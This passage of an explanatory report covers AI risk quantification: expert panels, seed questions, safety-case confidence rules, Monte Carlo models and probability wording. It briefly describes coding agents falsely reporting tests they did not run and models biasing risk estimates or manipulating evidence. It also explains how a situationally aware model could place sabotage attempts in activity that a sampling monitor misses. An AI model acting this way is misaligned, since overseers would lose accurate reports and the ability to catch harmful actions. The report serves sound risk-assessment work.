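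Equal weighting is also sensible when there are few seed questions, because weights based on performance would then depend heavily on luck. It takes less work too, since nobody has to write or answer seed questions. Although the experts in the 33 studies were often badly calibrated, averaging their distributions with equal weights worked tolerably well, and no equal-weight combination had a calibration score below 0.04.

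A company shouldn't weight assessors by reputation instead of their performance on seed questions. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with experience and publications but not with performance. Weights based on citations could also produce badly calibrated combined judgments. If the company has no good seed questions for its three researchers, it should weight them equally, even if one is famous.

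### Human and model panels on cyber risk

The organisation SaferAI has used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe asking nine cybersecurity experts about ransomware attacks on small businesses. The experts estimated how the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the damage would change if criminals had an AI that could solve particular benchmark tasks. They made their first estimates alone, discussed them in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and then gave final estimates.

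Murray and colleagues had to approach 43 experts to recruit nine. Each expert gave up to 50 sets of estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so the human panel assessed only one of nine attack scenarios.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while a guess about the number of attackers has no upper limit.

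Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgment. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This suggests that some experts were over- or underconfident, but it doesn't test calibration, because an expert with better information may be right to give a narrow range far from everyone else's.

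Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, which would mean that AI hinders the attackers. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, however hard. Murray and colleagues weighted the nine experts equally, so these answers counted as much as any others. Software could flag such answers for the expert to confirm or correct.

For the other eight scenarios, they simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists and asking it to answer as each one. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two panels, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and these differences compounded, so the increase in total risk from AI was sometimes more than ten times larger with the human estimates than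 with the model's.

Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth, but the model made at least one kind of logical error. It sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve harder tasks would help attackers less, even though, according to the prompt, this AI could also solve all the easier tasks. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this isn't reassuring because all five were the same model. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the five would be worth about 1.2 independent experts by the formula for effective sample size.

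Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Murray also co-wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts and explains more generally why useful estimates are hard to get. They require people who understand both a field such as virology and what AI can do in it, and few people do. Good general forecasters might fill some of the gap, but the workshop did not settle whether they can judge something as technical as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

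Jackson and colleagues consider simulated experts promising because they are cheap and always available, but raise several doubts. There are few true answers to check them against. Using a language model to estimate the danger of language models is also circular, and a more capable model might bias its answers if it detected their purpose. Policymakers may trust a model's estimate less than a person's even when the two are equally accurate. A company could reduce these problems by using models from several developers, testing them on the same seed questions as its human experts, and reporting the two panels' results separately.

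### Seed questions for dangerous AI behaviour

None of the 33 studies was about AI, so anyone who applies the classical model to AI risk will have to write new seed questions. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people and the results don't predict performance in the expert's own field. The answers to good questions come from unpublished data, forthcoming reports or unusual breakdowns of existing data.

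For the coding agent, the company could ask its researchers to estimate:

- the share of sessions in an unpublished log in which last year's agent reported tests it had not run
- the rate of false test reports that a second evaluator will find in a trial that is already under way
- the median cost of the outages in a large customer's private incident records
- the share of faulty code changes that the customer's reviewers caught before release

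The last two are about harm and about people's defences. They matter because skill at forecasting capabilities may not carry over to forecasting harm.

Basing all ten questions on next year's benchmark scores would be a mistake, because a single unexpected jump in AI progress could put all ten answers in an expert's top bin. The calibration score would count this as ten errors, although the expert had made only one. The model would then give most weight to whoever had expected the fastest progress, even though expecting fast progress may have little to do with judging harm well. This is a realistic worry, because nearly everyone in Todd's review of AI forecasts erred in the same direction.

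Some test questions should also have very small numbers as answers, since a good record on ordinary probabilities doesn't show that an assessor can estimate tiny ones. Large searches of logs could supply such questions. For example, before Anthropic widened its search for security incidents, it could have asked its assessors how many new serious incidents it would find.

Keeping the test answers secret is harder here than in ecology or volcanology. A developer's own staff may have seen the internal data, and a language model's training data may include published answers. The organisers should ask each expert to declare any answers they already know, and should test models only on data created after their training. Outsiders also need to be convinced that the questions are relevant. A regulator that doubts that guessing the contents of old logs shows skill at judging future harm will have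 no reason to accept the weights.

### Two camps behind one average

Suppose five assessors put the risk of a severe outage at 0.1% and five put it at 20%. The mean is about 10%, the same as if all ten had said 10%, so the mean alone doesn't show the split. The company needs to know about the split because the two groups may disagree about one checkable fact, such as whether customers let the agent release code without review.

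Other formulas don't solve this problem. The median of the split panel is also about 10%, and averaging the log-odds gives 1.6%. None of the assessors believes either figure. Performance weights might favour one camp, but if both camps did equally well on the seed questions, the result would still fall between their estimates.

A few high estimates can have a similar effect. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the distribution built from the human experts' answers was so lopsided that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. Most of the probability was therefore on risks below the mean, with a small chance of a much higher risk.

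A company should publish the spread of assessors' estimates when they would lead to different ratings or decisions, or when one or two people largely determine the average. With fewer than about a dozen assessors, it can list every final estimate without names. For a larger panel, it should give a chart or a count of how many people chose each rating level. If every estimate falls well inside "very low", a combined figure and range are enough for the main text.

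The spread is more useful if the company also gives the assessors' reasons. It could write, for example, that five assessors put the chance of a severe outage in the first year near 0.1% because they expect customers to review the agent's code, and that another five put it near 20% because they don't expect this. Readers who know whether their own organisation would review the code can then tell which estimate is more relevant to them.

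A developer can also publish the spread when its staff can't agree. Anthropic, for example, could have reported the lowest and highest figures its staff defended for the risks from automated research, instead of giving none. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of the damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. The same could be true of two groups of assessors. If both groups would first require a human to approve every release, the company can adopt that safeguard before it knows which group is right.

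## Carrying doubt from the parts of an argument to the overall rating

The company's rating depends on more than whether customers review the coding agent's work. Suppose "minor" is right only if customers review the code, the trial resembled real use and the graders missed nothing serious. An assessor who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 73% sure of all three ($0.9^3$). Every extra condition lowers the figure, so an assessor can be comfortable with each step of an argument and still have little reason to trust its conclusion.

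A safety case sets out an argument in full, with a claim about safety at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The top claim is usually stated without a level of confidence, for example that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, so readers have to work out how sure to be of it.

### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried two rules for calculating that confidence. Both come from Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases.

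They used a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse. Its main claim is that if somebody used the AI for a new type of cyberattack, the developer would detect this and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on three smaller claims: that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that staff update the safety case within five days, and that they take the AI offline within one day. For each smaller claim, an assessor judges how strongly the evidence supports it and whether the evidence is reliable. A seventh judgment is whether the three claims together establish the seven-day limit.

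If $p_i$ is the confidence in component $i$, the *product rule* multiplies the confidences:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

The *sum-of-doubts rule* adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 1, which gives a lower limit:

$$P \geq 1 - \left[(1-p_1) + (1-p_2) + \dots + (1-p_n)\right]$$

Barrett and colleagues first tried made-up confidence levels, such as 60% for the detection claim and 80% for taking the AI offline. The product rule gave an overall confidence of about 20%. The sum-of-doubts rule gave zero, because the doubts added up to more than 100%.

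They then worked backwards from an overall confidence of 95%. If all seven components have the same confidence $p$, the product rule requires $p^7 = 0.95$, so $p$ is 99.27%. The sum-of-doubts rule requires $7(1-p) = 0.05$, so $p$ is 99.29%. The table compares the rules at other levels.

| Confidence in each of seven components | Product rule | Sum-of-doubts rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 0% |
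| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

An assessor who is rightly 99.3% confident is wrong about once in 140 judgments. Barrett and colleagues think this level of confidence would be extremely hard to achieve for any claim in their example, and full safety cases are much larger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published cases from several fields, which contain an average of 110 pieces of evidence. If a conclusion needed all 110 to be sound and they failed independently, 99.3% confidence in each would give only 46% confidence in the conclusion.

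These totals are low partly because of the rules. Both rules treat every component as necessary, but the seven-day claim would still be true if detection took two days and the update took three. The result is therefore better understood as confidence that the argument works as written, and the conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. Adding any claim that is less than certain also lowers the total, so a developer could raise its score by leaving out a doubtful claim. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the figures by hand to allow for this, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make results harder to reproduce.

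### When steps fail together

The product rule is exact only if the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the sum-of-doubts rule too, but that rule holds without it. The chance that at least one component fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, however they are related. It equals the sum when no two components fail together.

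At the other extreme, all the components might fail together or not at all. Confidence in the whole argument would then equal confidence in its weakest component. With seven components at 95% each, overall confidence could be anywhere from 65% to 95%, and would be about 70% if the components were independent.

In the cyber example, the same team and budget might support monitoring, updating the safety case and taking the AI offline. A badly run team could fail at all three, so the failures overlap. When every step of an argument must hold, this overlap makes the product rule too pessimistic.

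The effect reverses when any one of several safeguards or arguments would be enough. Two independent arguments for the same claim, each 90% likely to be sound, give 99% confidence that at least one is sound. If both rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and each is still 90% likely to be sound overall, the combined figure falls to 94.7%. Adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption cannot raise it above 95%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a proposed framework for assessing robots and similar systems, therefore recommends that an assurance case show which assumptions are shared.

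A developer's monitoring of its own models raises the same problem. Mowshowitz summarises one of Anthropic's arguments as being that a model would have to think about sabotage so much before succeeding once that monitors would catch it. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a 25% sample of certain potentially impactful actions by coding agents. If a model made 20 harmful attempts in that traffic and the sampling were random, the chance that the monitor read none of them would be 0.3% ($0.75^{20}$). But Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring misses some agent activity in ways that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict. If the model made all 20 attempts within that unmonitored activity, the monitor would read none of them.

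### Multiplying words

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment into three types: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. As Mowshowitz quotes the report, each type of risk is the product of three factors:

$$R = \sum_{i} P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the chance that misalignment of type $i$ occurs, $H_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_i$ is the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if somebody can measure the factors. Anthropic argues for its ratings in words.

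Suppose a developer writes that a type of misalignment is "unlikely", that its harm would be "low" and that this harm is "likely to be mitigated". Three readers might translate these words into numbers as follows, measuring harm on a scale where 100 is the worst catastrophe considered.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| "Low" harm | 1 | 5 | 20 |
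| Share not prevented | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Total risk | 0.001 | 0.1 | 3.6 |

C's total is 3,600 times A's, yet both readings are defensible. A's probabilities fit the IPCC's definitions of "unlikely" and "likely", and C's fit the definitions US intelligence analysts use. "Low" harm has no standard definition.

Choosing one official scale would still leave a wide range for the total. Multiplying the probability of an "unlikely" event by the chance that it isn't mitigated, when mitigation is "likely", gives 4% to 20% on the US intelligence scale and zero to 11% on the IPCC's. A developer that wants its factors to produce a meaningful total has to set its own range for each one.

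### One false assumption behind several factors

Each factor also has to be conditional on the ones before it. $U$ should be the share of harm that nobody prevents, given that the misalignment has occurred and gone unnoticed. Mowshowitz objects on these grounds to Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". He argues that if a model were misaligned across many situations and nobody had noticed, the company probably wouldn't have mitigated the harm either. Anthropic discusses this problem, but he thinks the company underestimates how wrong its picture of the world would have to be in that case.

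Anthropic's assumption that its models lack strong covert capabilities affects both factors. To see how much this could matter, suppose an assessor gives the assumption a 10% chance of being false and chooses these illustrative values:

| | Assumption true (90%) | Assumption false (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of severe hidden misalignment | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that nobody prevents the harm | 10% | 90% |
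| Chance of both | 0.1% | 18% |

An assessor who simply accepted the assumption would put the chance of unprevented harm at 0.1%. One who averaged each row first would get 2.9% and 18%, and multiplying these gives 0.52%. Both answers are too low. The correct method is to multiply within each column and then average:

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 18\% = 1.89\%$$

This is 19 times the first answer and 3.6 times the second. About 95% of the risk comes from the case where the assumption is false, even though the assessor considers that case unlikely.

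More capable models could undermine more of the evidence at once. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) anticipates that when AI can automate research, it may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. The policy recommends that developers then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. If a company used one model to run the tests, grade the logs and review the safety case, these three checks would look separate but could all fail for the same reason.

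### Carrying ranges through a simulation

Quantitative risk models replace the single number for each factor with a range. In Murray and colleagues' method, a model of cyberattacks has four kinds of input: how many groups attack, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The modellers fit a probability distribution to experts' estimates of each input. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws one random value from every distribution and combines the values into a yearly loss. The spread of these losses is the model's estimate of the risk.

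For example, suppose the middle estimates are 20 groups, 10 attempts per group each year, a 2% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The middle estimate for the yearly loss is then $4 million. Suppose also that each input's 90% range runs from a third of its middle value to three times it. Multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends would give a range from about $49,000 to $324 million. But if the inputs are independent and lognormal, the simulation's 90% range would be roughly $440,000 to $36 million. It is narrower because all four inputs would exceed their high ends together only about once in 160,000 draws.

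That narrowing depends on the four inputs being independent. A new AI model that attracts more groups would probably also help them attack more often and succeed more often. If all four inputs rose and fell together perfectly, the wide range would be correct. Modellers can build such links into the simulation, but Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook them.

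Murray and colleagues accept that demanding near-certainty about every step is partly a problem for their method too, but they believe simulation still allows confident conclusions. Their reasoning makes sense for claims about quantities. An assessor who doubts an input can widen its range and make a less exact claim, such as being 90% confident that the loss will stay below some large figure. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar choice for safety cases, in which a developer can claim that a system poses no cyber risk, or claim with more confidence that the chance of losses above a stated amount is below a stated percentage.

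### What the interval leaves out

A simulated range covers uncertainty about the inputs, assuming that the model contains the right pathways and connects them correctly. Murray and colleagues state that their experts' ranges reflect uncertainty only within the bounds of the model.

It is hard to include every pathway. Murray and colleagues sort attackers, targets and methods into categories that give 560 possible combinations, and keep a representative few. They also warn that breaking an attack into detailed steps inevitably omits routes that an expert making one overall estimate might have allowed for. Different experts may imagine different routes for the same step, so combining their answers can produce a scenario that none of them would recognise.

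Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's claim that its list of eight pathways to catastrophe is sufficient. He argues that control over the listed dangers is little evidence about unlisted ones, because the company had thought specifically about how to handle the eight. He also points to the failures at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face incident, where much of the harm was incidental. Anthropic's analysis focuses on intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes.

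Expert review is better at catching wrong numbers than missing pathways. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was the only reviewer, and the test didn't show whether he would have noticed a missing step or scenario.

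An assessor can include doubt about the model by treating it as one more uncertain assumption. Suppose the simulation puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, but the assessor sees a 5% chance that the model omits something important, in which case the risk would be 10%. The overall figure is

$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 10\% \approx 0.6\%$$

Most of this risk comes from outside the model. If better data halved the simulated risk, the total would fall only to about 0.55%. The 5% and the 10% are guesses, but publishing 0.1% alone would also mean guessing that the model omits nothing important.

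### MIRI's criticism of safety frameworks

An essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a broader complaint about such omissions. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by early 2025. These documents set out how a company will detect and respond to dangerous capabilities. (The essay gives its authors' views and does not speak for all of MIRI.)

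They found that none of the companies stated how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating that risk. They also think the companies' wording hides doubt. They inserted "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its safety standard was appropriate for all its current models. They inserted "assessed as" into Google DeepMind's wording about models that reach a dangerous capability level, because a test can miss a capability that the model has.

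Anthropic had promised to make a compelling case that no threat it left unevaluated carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues' most important point is that the case should cover the total risk from all the unevaluated threats together. If a company omitted 50 independent threats, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, it could truthfully call each one small, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5%. They also note that Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough, which is a reason for more doubt about the total.

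Some of this criticism is out of date. Anthropic's current policy requires its risk reports to assess the overall level of risk, and the August report lists ways its argument about misalignment could be wrong, including a sudden change in capabilities as models grow. But readers can't tell how much the overall rating of "low" allows for threats that nobody has thought of.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers, even if they are guesses, and revise them as understanding improves. They expect critics to dispute the numbers and see that as the purpose of publishing them. They also suspect that companies avoid honest estimates because the results would look unacceptable. The missing estimates in the frameworks don't establish this, since a company's staff may have no good way to produce them. A missing estimate also doesn't show that the risk is high, but it leaves a claim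 that the risk is low with little support.

### Using the sums to find the weakest step

Other specialists worry, conversely, that putting numbers on the steps of an argument would be invented precision. Nobody has a record that could distinguish 99.3% confidence in a claim about AI from 98%, yet over seven steps the product rule gives an overall confidence of 95% in the first case and 87% in the second. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method they used, advise caution about the absolute figures because judgments of evidence are subjective and the rules are conservative. Bloomfield and Rushby would use such figures mainly for less critical systems, and so not for most catastrophic risks.

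More elaborate methods don't remove this difficulty. A Bayesian network, for example, can represent alternative lines of support and give some claims more influence than others, but each step then requires several numbers. Diemert and Weber estimate that applying one to an argument of about 350 parts would take 480 decisions and 14 hours, even with software filling in most of the settings. They estimate 26 hours for another method, which records belief and confidence separately. These times are modest for a company that publishes a 186-page risk report, but they are based on an average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence, which seems optimistic when experts disagree about what a test shows.

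The objection is persuasive against using a calculated total to certify that a system is safe, but weaker against using it to decide what to investigate. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the second use with two possible flaws in their cyber argument. Ruling out the first would raise confidence in the detection claim from 60% to 85%, and ruling out the second would raise confidence in taking the AI offline from 80% to 90%. Under the product rule, the first improvement would raise the total by 42% and the second by 12.5%, whatever the confidence in the other components. They would also consider how likely each flaw is to be real and how much work it would take to find out.

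The ranking can still be wrong if the inputs are wrong. If confidence in the detection claim were already 75%, ruling out its flaw would raise the total by only 13%, and the two steps would be about equally worth investigating. An assessor should vary the inputs and check whether the same step still ranks first.

In the earlier example about covert capabilities, if the chance that the assumption is false were 3% instead of 10%, the total risk would fall from 1.89% to 0.64%, which could easily change the rating. But 85% of the risk would still come from the possibility that the assumption is false. Better safeguards for the case in which it is true would barely reduce the total, so the developer should test for covert capabilities first, whichever figure is closer to the truth.

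## Whether stating numbers improves decisions

Putting numbers on an argument can show an assessor which step to test first, but it may not help the people who read the rating and act on it. Numbers might make the assessor's judgment more *accurate*, help readers *understand* it, or lead to a better *decision*, and achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. The company with the coding agent could receive an accurate estimate that 3% of sessions contain a false test report, understand it, and still mistakenly release the agent without human review.

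The experiments on probability words mostly settled the question of understanding in favour of numbers. The evidence on accuracy and decisions is more mixed.

One well-known decision seems to have suffered from a vague phrase. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) as a warning against vague language. But nobody knows whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had read "30%".

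### What forecasts lose when rounded

Friedman, Baker and colleagues also tested whether precise forecasts contain more information than words can convey. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in the geopolitical tournament funded by US intelligence. The researchers moved each percentage to the middle of the range that a word might cover, then recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal ranges, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

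The table shows the average rise in the Brier score, where a rise means less accuracy.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ranges of the official US scale | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three equal ranges | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two equal ranges | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original scores were so good. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal ranges, raises the score to 0.005, which is about 13 times worse but still good.

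Most forecasters lost almost no accuracy with the official US scale. This favours words, but it assumes that readers convert each word to the exact middle of its official range, and the comprehension experiments show that many don't. The real loss is therefore probably larger. Scales with only two or three levels lose a lot of accuracy even under that assumption.

The results were mixed for the most extreme forecasts, which matter most for catastrophic risk. When the researchers rounded forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that range, the average Brier score for all forecasters got 3.4% worse, but the median score got 0.5% better. With a logarithmic score, which penalises misplaced certainty more, the median improved by 7.5%. About 19% of all forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and rounding reduces the penalty when such forecasts are wrong. Rounding extreme forecasts still made the superforecasters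 much less accurate, so their low probabilities contained information.

This suggests that a very small number is useful when the assessor has shown skill with small numbers, and may be worse than a vague word when they haven't. However, the study's lowest range was 0% to 14%, so it can't show whether anyone can tell 0.1% from 1%. Forecasts were also made, on average, only 76 days before the question closed, whereas AI risk reports often cover periods of years.

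### Words and percentages in officials' hands

Critics often say that numerical probabilities create an illusion of rigour, so that an official who reads "65%" will think somebody has measured the probability and will be too willing to act on it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with fictional decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Some participants read probabilities in words and others read the equivalent percentages, such as "65 percent" for "likely". They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and for waiting until they had more information.

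The experiment found no sign that numbers made people more willing to act. Among 1,458 people recruited online, support for the proposed actions was 0.45 points lower with percentages. In a group of 199 national security officials who saw only one version of the hostage scenario, support fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

The effect on professionals is less certain than it appears from those figures. Another 208 officials judged all three scenarios, and their overall support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The clearest drop in that group, 0.92 points, was again in the middle version of the hostage scenario. The safest conclusion is that percentages don't make officials reckless and sometimes make them more cautious. This may be because "65%" makes the 35% chance of failure easier to notice, while "likely" draws attention to success.

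The experiment shows that the format can change a choice, but not that it improves one, because the scenarios had no correct answers. More caution isn't necessarily better, and the researchers point out that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right.

But in a second experiment, people who gave their own estimates as percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases. The 208 officials and 1,561 people recruited online judged the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true. Five were forecasts, and the rest concerned facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The difference in overconfidence was greatest among the least accurate people.

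The researchers had suggested beforehand why this might happen. Someone who is nearly sure may start at 100% and come down only to 95%, whereas in words the same person might have chosen "very likely", which covers probabilities as low as 80%. In a safety report, the equivalent mistake would be to write "1%" for a risk that should have been put at 10%.

This result is compatible with the tournament study, which measured how much accuracy forecasters who already used percentages would lose by rounding. This experiment instead assigned people at random to use percentages or words. The tournament forecasters had also practised, and some had received training. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials. A company that wants numbers from its assessors should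 therefore train and score them, as well as adding a percentage box to its template.

### Averaging and multiplying

People who use risk ratings often have to combine them, for example by averaging three assessors' estimates or multiplying the chances that each of four safeguards fails. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments, with 213, 201, 26 and 343 participants, in which people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. People given single numbers were more accurate and more consistent than people given words. This was true of both intelligence analysts and other participants, and the result held after accounting for calculator use.

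The last experiment also tested ranges, such as 0.70 to 0.80, and people did no better with these than with words. Single numbers helped partly because people given them were more likely to calculate and less likely to guess. A range makes the calculation harder because people have to do it twice, once for each end. Four independent steps that each have a 75% chance of success have a 32% chance of all succeeding. If each chance is between 70% and 80%, the answer is between 24% and 41%.

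Replacing words with ranges helps readers understand what the assessor meant, but apparently doesn't help them do arithmetic with it. The simplest solution is to publish a single number with the range and say whether it is a mean or a median. An assessor who expects readers to combine several figures should also do the calculation for them, preferably with a simulation that accounts for how the steps depend on each other.

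### Credibility after the event

Assessors may avoid numbers because they expect to look foolish if an event they called improbable happens. Collins and Mandel (2019) examined this fear in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. They asked 258 people to imagine following a financial adviser's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or had about a 20% or 70% chance of doing so. Participants then learned what happened and rated the adviser.

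When an adviser gave a stock a low probability of rising and it rose anyway, an adviser who had said "20%" kept more credibility than one who had said "unlikely". When the stock fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" was more credible. Both differences were large. When the adviser had given a high probability, the format made no significant difference to credibility.

Collins and Mandel attribute this to the recommendations that words imply. Calling a rise in a stock "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, which looks wise if the stock falls and foolish if it rises. "A 20% chance" is less clearly advice. In a second experiment, words conveyed the implied recommendation more clearly than numbers did, but conveyed the probability less clearly.

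If the same pattern holds for safety reports, an assessor has a selfish reason to call a catastrophe "unlikely", because most improbable events don't happen and the word earns more credit when they don't. But people wanted the stock to rise, and they might judge forecasts of a catastrophe differently. Whether a forecast matched the outcome also affected credibility more than its format did. Advisers whose forecasts matched averaged 6.97 for credibility, and the others averaged 3.92, although a 20% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens.

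Collins and Mandel recommend giving forecasts as numbers and advice as reasoned arguments. For the coding agent, an assessor could write that the chance of a severe outage in the first year is 1%, and argue separately that customers should review the agent's code. A reader who disagrees with the advice can still use the forecast.

None of these experiments measured a decision with real consequences. The tournament study measured accuracy, the arithmetic experiments measured calculation, and in the others people responded to imagined situations. The experiments also dealt with topics such as foreign policy and investment, so applying their results to AI risk ratings is an extrapolation.

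### The probability at which a precaution pays

There is also a case for numbers that doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose the company can have a person review everything the coding agent releases. This would cost 1 unit and prevent an outage that would cost 200 units. If $p$ is the chance of the outage without review, the precaution is worth its cost when

$$p \times 200 > 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{1}{200} = 0.5\%$$

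If review would prevent only half of such outages, the threshold would double to 1%. In general, the threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it can be expected to prevent if the event would otherwise happen.

Suppose the assessor writes only that an outage is "very unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale means 0% to 10%. The expected loss is then anywhere from 0 to 20 units. Review costs 1 unit, so the company can't tell from the phrase whether to pay for it.

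The company could take the phrase to mean the middle of its range, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues did. At 5%, the expected loss is 10 units and review is clearly worthwhile. But if the assessor meant one in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.02 units, and the company would pay 50 times what the review was worth.

The US scale has a different problem. Its lowest phrase, "almost no chance", starts at 1%, so the company would pay for review whichever phrase was used. In *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words*, an earlier version of their paper, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2016) object that the US scale can't distinguish 1 in 20 from 1 in 100. If review cost 5 units instead of 1, it would be worth buying at 1 in 20, when the expected loss is 10, but not at 1 in 100, when the expected loss is 2.

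They also point out that good forecasters revise their estimates often and in small steps, which tend to be lost when the estimates are put into words. In the original example, a rise from 0.4% to 0.6% would change the company's decision, but both figures are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

A word can be enough when the whole range of probabilities it covers lies on one side of the threshold for taking a precaution. If the precaution cost 1 and the loss were 5, the threshold would be 20%, and an IPCC "very unlikely" (0–10%) would be enough to show that the precaution isn't worth taking. The assessor often can't know whether a word will be enough, because readers of the same report face different costs and losses.

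### When the width of the range matters

The company also needs to decide what to do with the assessor's confidence. If it has to make a single, final choice, only the mean probability matters. Suppose one assessor is sure that the chance of an outage is 0.4%. A second thinks there is an 80% chance that the right figure is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 1.6%. The second assessor's mean is also 0.4%:

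$$0.8 \times 0.1\% + 0.2 \times 1.6\% = 0.4\%$$

In both cases the expected loss without review is 0.8 units, which is less than the cost of review, so the company should do without it. (This assumes that the 200 units already include everything bad about an outage. If the loss could bankrupt the company, the figure should be higher.)

The two estimates lead to different choices if the company can run a test that reveals the right figure. The test can't help with the first estimate, because the company already knows the figure. With the second, the company would pay for review only if the test showed 1.6%. The table gives the expected cost of each option, excluding the price of the test.

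| Option | Sure that it is 0.4% | Either 0.1% or 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Review | 1 | 1 |
| Test, then choose | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The test is therefore worth up to 0.44 units to a company with the second estimate and nothing to a company with the first. Real tests are worth less because they make mistakes. If the test gave the right answer 80% of the time, whichever figure was correct, it would be worth about 0.22 units to the company with the second estimate.

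A wide range doesn't always make testing worthwhile. If the two possible figures were 0.01% and 0.45%, the second would be 45 times the first, but both would be below the 0.5% threshold, so testing couldn't change the decision about review. An assessor who knows the threshold should say whether the range crosses it, which is more useful to the company than "moderate confidence".

Width also matters when a decision is hard to reverse. Suppose a company is considering publishing a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, and can't recall them afterwards. Keeping them private for a year would cost 1 unit in lost benefits, while publishing them carries the second assessor's risk of losing 200. Publishing now has an expected cost of 0.8, so it looks better than never publishing. But waiting a tenth of the year for the test and then choosing has an expected cost of only 0.44:

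$$0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.44$$

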